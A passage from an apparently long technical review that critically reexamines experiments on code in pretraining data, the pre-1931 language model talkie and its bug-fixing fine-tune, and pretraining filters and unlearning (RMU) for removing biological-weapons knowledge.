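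The main comparison used four models, each with 470 million parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens. One trained only on text, and another on half text and half code. The third started with 200 billion tokens of code and the fourth with 200 billion tokens of half code and half text, and both then trained on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. In a final stage, all four trained on another 40 billion tokens of high-quality material, a fifth of it code. The last two columns give the scores after that stage.

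| Training | Reasoning | Knowledge | Coding | Final reasoning | Final knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.0 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 54.1 | 11.1 |
| Half code throughout | 51.8 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 53.2 | 11.1 |
| Half code, then mostly text | 53.0 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 54.9 | 10.9 |
| Code, then mostly text | 53.3 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 52.1 | 10.3 |

Aryabumi and colleagues report that code improved reasoning by 8.2% and world knowledge by 4.2%. These are relative gains of the third row over the first, measured before the final stage. Reasoning rose 4 points from 49. Knowledge rose only 0.4 points, or four more correct answers per thousand questions, but this is a 4.2% gain because the starting score was so low. Similarly, on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, including code in the final stage raised the score from 2.9% to 4.1%, a relative gain of 42%.

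Relative gains can also understate an improvement. Most of the reasoning benchmarks are multiple-choice, so guessing would earn a good part of the 49 points. A gain of 4 points is therefore a larger share of what the model had learned than of its total score.

The third headline figure is a 6.6% improvement in "win rate". Another language model judged pairs of answers to 200 open-ended requests. The figure is the share of requests where it picked the answer from a model trained with code, minus the share where it picked the text-only model's answer. That is a margin of about 13 requests, which could easily be due to chance. The figure also comes from the models in the second and fourth rows, not from the model that produced the other two figures.

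After the final stage, most of the advantage was gone. The best model with code led the text-only model by 0.8 points on reasoning and was 0.2 points behind on knowledge. The model that had started on pure code was 2 points behind on reasoning. By then the text-only model had also trained on 8 billion tokens of code, so perhaps a little code at the end is enough. In support of this, the model in the third row gained 1.9 points in reasoning from a final stage with code and nothing from one without. If that holds up, a developer could drop most but not all of the code with little loss in performance.

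### How much code, and when

In a second experiment, Aryabumi and colleagues trained six models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from none to all. Reasoning was best with 25% code, at 3.4% above text alone in relative terms. It held up until 75% code and then dropped quickly, to 18.3% below text alone at 100% code. Knowledge was 3.4% lower than with text alone at 25% code, 31% lower at 75% and 86% lower at 100%.

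These results cast doubt on the text-only baseline in the table. After 200 billion tokens, the half-code model scored 52.0 on reasoning. No mixture beat text alone by more than 3.4% at that length, so text alone should have scored at least 50.3. Yet the baseline in the table scored only 49.0 after twice as much training. Its knowledge score also looks low. A model trained on code alone scored 1.5, and if that was 86% below text alone, text alone scored about 11, compared with 9.5 in the table. Unless the two experiments averaged different benchmarks, either the longer training on text made the model worse or the baseline scored low by chance. Repeating the experiment would probably show a gain closer to 3.4% than to 8.2%.

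The order of training also matters. The model that started on pure code scored 15.5 on coding and 1.5 on knowledge after its first stage. After 200 billion tokens of mostly text, its coding score had fallen to 4.1 and its knowledge score had risen to 9.5, so a small model seems to keep mainly what it trained on last. It also matched the text-only model on knowledge with less than half as much text. A model this small apparently gains little from a second 200 billion tokens of text, so replacing them with code barely reduces its knowledge. A larger model, which can store more facts, might lose more.

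At 2.8 billion parameters, Aryabumi and colleagues describe comparisons only between models trained on code. Those models ranked in much the same order as the smaller ones, but this doesn't show whether text-only models fall further behind models trained on code at larger sizes.

### Replacing text with code, or adding code to text

Petty and colleagues measured the effect of code on each task in both their competitive design, where code replaces text, and their additive one, where code is added to text. For each mixture, they trained models with 374 million parameters from five random starting points. They then fitted a straight line to the scores on each task. The table gives the scores, in percent, that those lines predict.

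| Task | Replacing text: no code → 90% code | Adding code: no code → 50% code |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences into logical formulas (hard cases) | 18.6 → 31.8 | 16.2 → 24.5 |
| Five-digit arithmetic | 24.8 → 35.7 | 19.0 → 38.9 |
| Active sentences into passive ones | 89.4 → 52.0 | 77.5 → 64.4 |
| Meaning of a shared word part | 36.4 → 28.0 | 34.9 → 32.5 |
| General knowledge | 24.6 → 17.0 | 24.0 → 19.2 |

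The hard cases of the first task put familiar phrases in a new position. Phrases like "on the bed" describe only the object of a sentence during fine-tuning, but they describe the subject in the test. Training on code improved scores on these cases. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because models trained on the same amount of extra text didn't improve. Getting better at closing brackets doesn't explain it either, because the share of formulas with balanced brackets barely changed. But when the task required a more cumbersome kind of formula, scores on the hard cases stayed near zero with every training mixture.

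Arithmetic also improved. When code replaced text, scores peaked at 40–50% code and then tended to fall, which a straight line can't show. In the additive design, the fitted lines for arithmetic include no text-only control, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

The losses were in syntax (the passive sentences), morphology (the word parts) and facts about the world, such as how many legs a horse has. The loss was largest on the passive task, but its size is uncertain. Adding text instead of code also lowered the score, from 91.3% to 81.7%, so code probably caused only part of the loss. The fitted lines for adding code and adding text also start 14 points apart, although they represent the same models when nothing is added. Petty and colleagues list a test of implied meaning among the tasks that code harmed, but the fitted effect on that test is about one point at most, and slightly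 positive when code is added.

To check whether code helps overall, they fitted lines for all non-programming tasks in BigBench, a large collection of varied tests. They then shuffled the code shares within each task and refitted the lines to see what chance would produce. For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, code made the effects significantly more uneven and significantly improved the upper quartile, but the average effect was not significant (p = 0.10). Training a small general model without code would therefore probably make it worse at a few structured tasks and better at some others, with little change on average.

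### Why code seems both to help and to harm knowledge

Petty and colleagues found that mixing code and text throughout training lowers scores on world knowledge. As they point out, Aryabumi and colleagues found the same in *To Code, or Not to Code?*. In that paper, the model trained on half code throughout scored 8.1 on knowledge, against 9.5 for text alone. The paper's headline gain of 4.2% comes from a different model, which trained on code early and then on 200 billion tokens of mostly text. None of Petty and colleagues' models had a long stretch of text at the end.

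Training on less text explains some of the loss in the competitive design. It can't explain the loss in the additive design, where every model trained on the same amount of text. There, code may have taken up capacity that a small model would otherwise have used to store facts, or the model may have forgotten facts while training on the code in between. In either case, a developer who removes code from a small model's training data should expect its factual knowledge to improve slightly, if it changes at all.

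### Removing only the programs

Zhao and colleagues removed code and mathematics, in separate experiments, from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. In the code experiment, they took out only standalone programs, which they had already stripped of comments and explanations. They kept mixed material, such as explanations of finance or science problems that include snippets of code. They filled the gap with more data from the rest of the corpus, in its original proportions.

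In the main model, including the programs lowered mathematics scores by an average of 14.38% in relative terms. The effect was smaller in the four other models, where removing the programs raised the average of the mathematics test scores by about 1 to 2 points. In all four, scores on MATH rose by 3 to 7 points, but scores on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell. OlympiadBench was one of the tests that the programs had harmed most in the main model.

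The models trained without programs also trained on more mathematics, so their gain in mathematics doesn't show that code interferes with mathematical reasoning. If programs made up a fifth of the corpus, for example, removing them would leave room for 25% more of everything else. The gain is still a benefit for a developer with a fixed training budget.

Common sense improved a little too. On HellaSwag, removing the programs added 1.2 to 1.7 points in all four models.

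Zhao and colleagues think their results conflict with those of Aryabumi and colleagues partly because the two groups defined code differently. Aryabumi and colleagues included markup, the formatted text behind web pages and documentation. More than half of their markup files were Markdown, which is often ordinary prose with a few symbols. This can explain only part of the difference, because markup made up just a fifth of the code in their code-first model. The two groups also removed different data. Aryabumi and colleagues' text-only baseline was trained without programs or StackExchange discussions, while the models that Zhao and colleagues trained without programs still saw explanations containing code. If those explanations, rather than the programs, help reasoning, removing only the programs should do no harm and removing both should do a little. The two experiments found roughly this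 pattern.

Keeping the mixed material can leave a model able to write code, which is a drawback for a developer worried about malware. The 5-billion-parameter model still solved 25.0% of HumanEval's coding problems when trained without the programs, compared with 48.8% when trained with them. The 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 24.4% to 2.4%.

### Structure without the programs

If code does help reasoning, the cause could be its logic, its layout, its precise vocabulary or the English around it. Waheed and colleagues tested these possibilities by altering the code in their fine-tuning data and training a separate model on each version, in 3,331 runs. They altered meaning by renaming variables to numbered placeholders, replacing keywords with nonsense words or swapping comments between programs. They altered structure by deleting all the spaces and line breaks, or by having a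 language model rewrite each program as pseudocode, a flowchart or numbered steps in plain English.

Damaging the code's structure hurt performance more than damaging its meaning, especially on mathematics and code. Training on programs with absurd, misleading comments worked nearly as well as training on the originals. But the "structural" group mixes very different alterations, including pseudocode and flowcharts. Outside code generation, these two often did as well as real code or better, while using far fewer tokens. The plain-English steps generally did worst, although they described the same procedures in the same order. So a visible layout of branches and loops seems to matter, while exact syntax doesn't seem to matter much.

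All of these models had already learned from code in pretraining, so the experiment shows which features of code help in further training of a model that already knows code. A model without that background might learn more from the English steps. The choice of programming language mattered less. Python often did best for language tasks, and Java and Rust were often among the best for mathematics.

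Zhao and colleagues looked for the same kind of structure outside code. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary web text, then used it to pick out the documents in their mathematics data that looked most like code. These were mostly long, indented derivations with explicit steps. Increasing their share of the mathematics data, while keeping the total amount of mathematics fixed, raised mathematics scores by an average of 17.56% in relative terms. Scores on hard tests such as MATH rose by 23%, but GSM8K scores fell by 6% and programming scores fell by about 1%. The chosen documents were about five times as long as a typical problem in MATH, so the gain may come as much from more thorough explanations as from their layout.

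In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that structure can help without any meaning. Before ordinary pretraining, they trained models on sequences generated by simple rules, such as balanced brackets, sorted lists and the contents of a stack as items are added and removed. When small models were trained on brackets first, their accuracy at retrieving one item from a long list rose from 10% to 98%. Shuffling the symbols within the training sequences removed the benefit. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also removed it, so the benefit didn't come only from the sizes of the weights.

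Models that trained on a small amount of this material before real data needed only 55% as much ordinary text, 67% as much code or 86% as much mathematics to reach the same loss as models that skipped it. The largest models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on at most 10.5 billion tokens, so the benefit might shrink in longer runs, as the benefit of pretraining on English did when Python became plentiful.

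The models in that experiment were trained on C4, which contains little code, so they were already close to general models without code. Jiang and colleagues got them to learn faster with sequences that contain no usable programming knowledge. A developer could try the same thing to make up for whatever reasoning a model loses when code is left out. Measuring how much it makes up for would require training a third model that starts with the same amount of real code instead of those sequences.

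## A model that knows nothing after 1930, taught to program

Text printed before 1931 contains no stray code that could help a general model learn to program. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained only on such text, and another developer has since fine-tuned it to fix software bugs. It fixed slightly fewer bugs than a matching model trained on the modern web. But both models failed about 95% of the tasks, so a larger difference could appear in stronger models.

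### Talkie and its modern twin

Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Levine and colleagues set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because works published by then are in the public domain in the United States. They also trained a twin with the same architecture and training compute on FineWeb, a corpus of modern web pages, and released it so that others could make controlled comparisons. Apart from chance, any difference between the two models should come from their training text.

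The comparison removes more than off-task knowledge, though. Talkie had plenty of opportunity to learn about off-task subjects such as Roman history, law and cookery. It lacks everything modern, which includes television and the Cold War but also the code, manuals and discussions of software found on the web. A gap in programming would therefore probably overstate how much the off-task knowledge helps. The comparison also can't show how a model trained on code alone would do, because both models learned from a huge amount of ordinary English.

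On standard tests, talkie did worse than its twin on average. It scored about the same on language understanding and numeracy but worse on knowledge. Dropping the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 removed about half of the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

Poor transcription probably hurts the model a lot. Software had to convert every scanned page into text, and it makes many mistakes with old print. In a sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, stray symbols break up words in almost every line. Levine and colleagues compared models trained on machine and human transcriptions of the same texts. Averaged over 63 tests, raw machine transcriptions gave 30% of the learning efficiency of human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

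They don't define learning efficiency exactly, but if it works like the compute ratio, talkie's 260 billion tokens were equivalent to only about 180 billion clean ones. The twin learned from text that was digital from the start. Some of talkie's deficit therefore comes from bad scans, a problem that a developer who removed off-task knowledge from a modern corpus wouldn't have.

### A second model, from 1913

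*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model, TypewriterLM. It has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, almost all of it from books in Harvard's library. Because there was so little text, the model trained on it about 2.6 times.

They tested whether modern benchmarks are fair to old models, but they didn't test programming. They kept only the questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, from HellaSwag, the test of choosing a plausible continuation. Then they had Anthropic's modern model Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite those questions in the prose of around 1800. Scores are percentages, and guessing gives 25%.

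| Model | Parameters | Original | Timeless topics | Rewritten in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Changing the style of the questions made a large difference, while changing their topics did little. Talkie was 16 points behind Qwen3-4B on the original test and less than 2 points behind on the rewritten one. The rewritten questions put modern models at a disadvantage, as the originals do old models, so a fair estimate of the gap probably lies between the two. Much of what looks like missing common sense in an old model may be unfamiliarity with modern English, which also makes a programmer's request harder for the model to read.

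The 1913 model is weak in any style. It scored 27.9% on ARC-Challenge, a school science test where guessing would give about 25%. GPT-2 XL scored 28.2%. Both scores are too close to chance for the comparison to mean much, though Luo, Shinnick and colleagues take it as a sign that the 1913 model has some reasoning ability. Talkie scored 35.6% and Qwen3-4B 51.6%.

Modern text can also slip into an old corpus, for example through a recent introduction to an old book or a wrong date in a library catalogue. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to filter out such text, but talkie still learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues tested several models on 1,744 historical events. The answers from talkie's chat version showed some real knowledge of 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it, or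 about nine events. The team traced the 1913 model's knowledge of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a periodical filed under the year of its first volume.

The test probably misses some leaks, since talkie couldn't describe nearly half of the events that its training data should have covered. A leak about the United Nations hardly matters for programming, though. Only leaked text about computers would spoil the experiment, and talkie's first attempts at Python suggest that its training data contained very little of it.

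### Python from a few examples

Levine and colleagues tested several pairs of old and modern models of matching design on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The old models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with more training compute.

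All of their correct answers were one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or slight changes to an example. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It did so by copying the encoding line and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but a model that copies the example and makes small random changes would also sometimes change the right sign, and 100 attempts give it many chances to do so. To rule this out, we would need to know how often talkie made other one-character changes to the same line.

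The modern models were trained on real code, so the large gap on this test mostly measures the value of training on any code at all. Teaching both models to program first would be a fairer test of what the rest of the modern web contributes.

### Fixing real bugs

A developer who goes by ricdomolm did this with the two 13-billion-parameter models and tested them on a 446-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. The model explores the project and edits files by typing commands, and it succeeds if the project's tests then pass.

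The training material was 100,000 transcripts of an AI agent doing similar work on artificial tasks. *SWE-smith* describes how to make such tasks automatically, by altering working software until some of its existing tests fail. Its dataset has 50,000 tasks from 128 software projects.

ricdomolm says the two models were trained with the same recipe and data, and all the listed settings match, including the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps (2,016). The one visible difference is that ricdomolm reset a token that marks chat turns in the modern model, which seems unlikely to matter much. ricdomolm reports five test runs for the old model in *talkie-1930-coder* and three for the modern model in *talkie-web-coder*.

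| Starting model | Tasks solved in each run | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (text to 1930) | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 20.0 | 4.48% ± 0.69 |
| Modern twin (web text) | 31, 23, 23 | 25.7 | 5.75% ± 1.04 |

The gap is only 1.27 percentage points, or between five and six of the 446 tasks, but both scores are so low that the old model solved 22% fewer tasks than the modern one.

The gap could also be due to chance. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, which describe how much single runs vary, not margins of error for the averages. Most of the web model's lead comes from its one run with 31 solved tasks; its other two runs only equalled the old model's best two. Randomly reassigning the eight results, five to one model and three to the other, would produce a gap at least this large in either direction one time in eight. A standard 95% confidence interval for the gap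 runs from about 4 tasks in the old model's favour to about 15 in the web model's favour. The runs are therefore compatible with no difference between the models, and also with a web model that solves three quarters more tasks than the old one.

Ten runs of each model would narrow this range and probably show whether these two particular models differ. But repeating the test measures only the randomness in a finished model's answers. ricdomolm fine-tuned each model once, and repeating the fine-tuning with the data in a different order might have shifted either score by a few tasks. The web model's pretraining data may also have included text about some of these projects, or even these bugs, which would give it an advantage unrelated to general knowledge.

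### Close to the floor

Both models do this work poorly. In *mini-coder*, a 2025 project by the same developer, Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters scored 18.6% and 26.8% on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on 400,000 transcripts. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 40.2% in *SWE-smith*.

Tests tend to hide differences between models when the models fail most of the tasks. A model that solves 20 tasks out of 446 presumably solves the easiest ones, which may require little more than recognizing a familiar kind of mistake. If modern knowledge helps with harder tasks, such as working out what a vague bug report means, this test couldn't show it, because both models fail those tasks. The gap in percentage points would also be larger if the scores were near 50%, where the same odds ratio would separate a score of 50% from one of about 56.5%.

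The models' short context windows may be one reason for the low scores. Wang, in *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, lists a context window of 2,048 tokens for talkie, so in pretraining it never processed more than a few pages at once. The bug-fixing test allowed up to 32,768 tokens. The twin has the same design, so both models probably had to learn to use long transcripts during fine-tuning, while also learning to program (or to program better, in the twin's case). If that was the main obstacle, the similar scores reflect a shared weakness and are weak evidence of what the twin learned from the web.

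Still, the web model scored much closer to the 1930 model than to a Qwen model with an eighth of its parameters. The Qwen models had four times as many transcripts and a far longer pretraining with much more code. Those advantages seem to matter more for programming ability than whether the general training text is old or modern.

### How much fine-tuning can hide

Two models may also end up alike because they learned nearly everything they use during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a third copy from random weights would test this. ricdomolm didn't do that, so we can't calculate the effective data transferred from either kind of text.

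Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, did include such models in a similar experiment. They used the Qwen2.5 architecture in four sizes and fine-tuned each model on about 100 billion tokens of programming problems with worked solutions. Some models started from random weights, some from pretraining on 10 billion tokens of general text, and some from Qwen's full pretraining on 18 trillion tokens. The table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench contest problems that each model solved in a single attempt.

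| Parameters | No pretraining | 10 billion tokens | 18 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.0 | 29.7 | 49.2 |
| 3 billion | 41.5 | 41.6 | 55.6 |
| 7 billion | 44.4 | 52.3 | 58.7 |
| 14 billion | 51.0 | 53.9 | 60.3 |

The models in the first column were trained only on programming problems and their solutions, which makes them about as narrow as a language model can be. The largest still solved half of the contest problems. Full pretraining added 9 points at that size, but this gain overstates the value of off-task knowledge, because the 18 trillion pretraining tokens contained plenty of code and the models without pretraining never got an equal amount of extra training of any kind.

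A short pretraining on general text helped the two larger models and hurt the smallest. Hassid and colleagues think it helped by giving the models better starting weights and some basic English, since the text wasn't chosen for its programming content. That fits talkie's result. If basic English is the main thing a programming model gets from general text, English from 1930 should do nearly as well as English from the web.

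Hassid and colleagues acknowledge that contest problems favour narrow models, because such problems require little knowledge of the world. The skill was also very specific, since models fine-tuned only on programming did badly at mathematics, whether or not they had been pretrained.

Talkie's fine-tuning used much less data. The 400,000 transcripts in *mini-coder* came to about 5.5 billion tokens, so talkie's 100,000 were probably around 1.4 billion, about a seventieth of what Hassid and colleagues used. After that much training, their models without pretraining were still well behind the others. Talkie's fine-tuning was therefore probably too short to teach bug-fixing from scratch, and the old books and newspapers must have helped it solve the 20 tasks.

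### Learning to follow instructions

A model that only predicts text from 1930 or earlier doesn't behave like an assistant, and the usual remedy is to fine-tune it on example questions and answers. Levine and colleagues built their examples from old reference books, because modern examples would have given the model modern knowledge. Etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias have a regular structure, so their entries are easy to turn into questions and answers.

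The next stage of training used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers to artificial prompts, such as requests to summarize a document. This training made talkie more likely to write the kind of answer that Claude judged better. On prompts kept out of training, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In the last round, talkie trained on selected conversations between itself and a larger Claude model.

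Claude both guided the training and gave the ratings, so talkie may partly have learned to produce what Claude rates highly. The training also affected style: after this stage, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters was responding in numbered lists like those in web articles.

Talkie looks weaker in outside tests. *Chronologic* (2026), which measures how well models represent the past, found that the chat version of talkie struggled even with fill-in-the-blank questions because the instructions were too complex for it. It did better at writing passages in the style of the past, where it beat GPT-4o. IFEval tests whether models obey explicit instructions. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues kept 263 of its prompts that would have made sense in the past, and talkie obeyed only 22.6% of the instructions in them by the strict count.

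Their own model gives some idea of how much Claude's coaching helped talkie. They limited each training answer to words from an old source passage, plus common words such as "the" and "this", so no modern model could add its own vocabulary. The version trained on 287,860 such answers did significantly worse than talkie on one of IFEval's four measures and about as well on the other three. It did this with little more than half of talkie's parameters, so Claude's coaching seems to have added little. With only 263 prompts, though, the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

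Nobody yet knows whether talkie follows instructions badly because it lacks modern knowledge. Testing this would require a chat version of its modern twin, but in late May 2026 the talkie team's page listed only talkie, its chat version and the untuned twin. The bug-fixing models offer a hint, since they had to read a request and reply in a fixed format. The old model managed this nearly as often as the modern one, though the scores are so low that they may not be a reliable comparison. Both started from the untuned models, so Claude's coaching did not affect that result.

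Instruction training also changes how much a model appears to know. Talkie correctly described and dated 2.9% of the events before its cutoff when untuned, and 34.5% after instruction training. It may have picked up a few facts from the conversations with Claude, but it probably improved mainly because it had learned to answer questions. A low score from an untuned model is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is missing, or that narrowing has worked.

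A larger pair of models, whose scores might rise well above the floor, would make the bug-fixing comparison much more informative. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a model at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), from September, still lists the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind, so the GPT-3-level model had apparently not been released by then.

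## Filtering out documents about biological threats

Talkie and its modern twin learned from almost entirely different text. A safety filter changes much less of the training text, because it removes only the documents on a dangerous subject. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In the most detailed public experiment on filtering, deleting up to a tenth of the documents caused no clear loss of general ability. That experiment didn't include programming tests, and the best evidence on programming comes from a shorter study by Anthropic.

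### A blocklist and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each, changing only the filter. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages, and finally on 50 billion tokens from a mix of more web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and instructions with answers.

The filter's first stage is a blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers related to biological threats and then discard the terms that weren't relevant on their own. This left 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "canarypox virus". This stage flags every document that contains at least two of them. On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

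The second stage is a small classifier that estimates the probability that a flagged document is about the unwanted subject. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at about 1%, so a flagged document was kept only if the classifier was almost certain that it was harmless. The blocklist alone removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the documents in the final stage of training. Adding the classifier lowered the second figure to 5.0%. Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

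Many of the deletions were mistakes. The filter threw out a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering. Most of the documents it removed from StackExchange were probably false positives, so it also removed a little material about programming. (Deleting single tokens instead of whole documents, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), would spare more of the harmless text.)

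All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones trained on some of the remaining documents twice. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier in the final stage, they replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that it had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same.

### Scores with and without the filter

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew about the removed subject with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model sees each answer separately and assigns it a probability. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice.

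The table gives the scores in percent. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The lenient classifier removed a document only if it was more likely than not to be relevant, which removed 0.9% of the web documents and 2.0% of the final stage.

| Filter on web pages / final stage | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, answers separate | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
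|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Lenient classifier / lenient classifier | 38.0 | 29.4 | 44.1 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 55.3 |
| Classifier / classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| Classifier / blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |
| Blocklist / classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Blocklist / blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |

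When the answers were separate, the four stricter filters lowered the score to about the level of guessing. On multiple choice, the most effective filter removed half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models scored lower because they were less familiar with multiple-choice tests. Training on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by the same 2 points, so the gap between them seems to reflect a difference in knowledge.

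The lenient filter removed only about a ninth as many web documents as the blocklist, but it achieved more than half of the best reduction in score on both versions of the test. Most of the documents the blocklist removed therefore contributed little to the model's knowledge of the unwanted subject.

### Is any general loss larger than the noise?

The largest fall in a general score is on MMLU, where two filtered models finished 1.7 or 1.8 points below the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues released only one model for each combination of filters, so their results don't directly measure how much scores vary between identical runs. But they also released copies of the models saved before the final stage, which give a rough idea. According to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page where the research group published the models, the MMLU scores at that point were 42.8% without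 a filter, 43.5% with the blocklist and 41.0% with the classifier.

The classifier removes only documents that the blocklist has already flagged, so it always removes fewer documents than the blocklist alone. Yet the model trained with the classifier scored 2.4 points lower than the one trained with only the blocklist. Lost knowledge can't easily explain that, which suggests that two runs can differ by about 2 points by chance. None of the drops in MMLU after the final stage is larger than that. The unfiltered model had the highest final MMLU score of the six, but there would be a one in six chance of that even if filtering made no difference.

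HellaSwag and PIQA scores hardly fell with any filter. LAMBADA scores rose by up to 7 points, but this is probably not a real benefit of filtering. The unfiltered model scored 47.1% on LAMBADA in the main comparison but 51.9% in a separate check, and the largest gain over the higher score is only about 2 points. The team reports that the average of the four general scores rose slightly with most of the filters, but that average depends heavily on the unstable LAMBADA score.

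Knowledge of related biology was the most likely to suffer, since the blocklist includes ordinary laboratory terms such as "bioinformatics" and "in situ hybridisation". O'Brien and colleagues tested this with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions and saw no notable fall in scores. They also found that replacing the deleted documents with general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. But MMLU has only about 450 questions on those two subjects, so a fall of a few points would be hard to tell from chance. The questions also stop at college level, and a researcher who works on viruses would probably notice the missing papers much sooner than a student would.

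The unfiltered model wasn't very capable. It scored 43.0% on the multiple-choice questions about threats, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger, scored 64.6%. None of the models in the experiment were trained as assistants, so the results can't show whether filtering affects how well a model follows instructions.

### Anthropic's measurements on code and prose

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic that did include code. The researchers pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on data filtered to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents, because the researchers built the filtered corpus from a larger pool.

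The researchers tried six ways of recognizing harmful documents, from matching the names of dangerous substances to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude did best on artificial test documents but was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model. They also tried a two-step filter, in which Claude checked the documents that the small model had flagged. Models trained with this filter answered slightly more of the harmful questions correctly than models trained with no filter. A classifier's score on artificial examples is evidently a poor predictor of how well it will work as a filter.

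With the small model alone, at the threshold they chose, the score on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

This effect is clearly larger than the noise but fairly small in absolute terms, partly because the unfiltered model knew so little about the subject. Chen, Tucker and colleagues found no significant worsening on MMLU, on its chemistry and biology questions, or in perplexity on code and prose. Results on mathematics were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others. Making the filter too aggressive mainly hurt performance on chemistry and biology.

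This is the most direct evidence here that removing dangerous science doesn't harm programming. The result is expected, since papers on nerve agents contain very little code, but it doesn't measure the harm precisely. A 1% rise in perplexity is a rise of 0.01 in loss, which in the earlier worked example was equivalent to losing about a tenth of the training compute. Finding no significant change in perplexity is reassuring only if the experiment could have detected a change that small. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the model still writes working programs, as Jha's results with randomly pruned models showed.

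### Unlearning with RMU

A developer who already has a trained model can try to remove the knowledge afterwards. The standard baseline for this is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget domain. It trains the model to minimize

$$\lVert h(x_F) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_R) - h_0(x_R) \rVert^2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's representation of a text $x$ at one chosen layer, and $h_0(x)$ is the same representation before unlearning. The first term pushes the representation of forget-domain text, $x_F$, towards a fixed random vector $u$, scaled by $c$, so that later layers receive noise. The second term keeps the representation of other text, $x_R$, close to its original value, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

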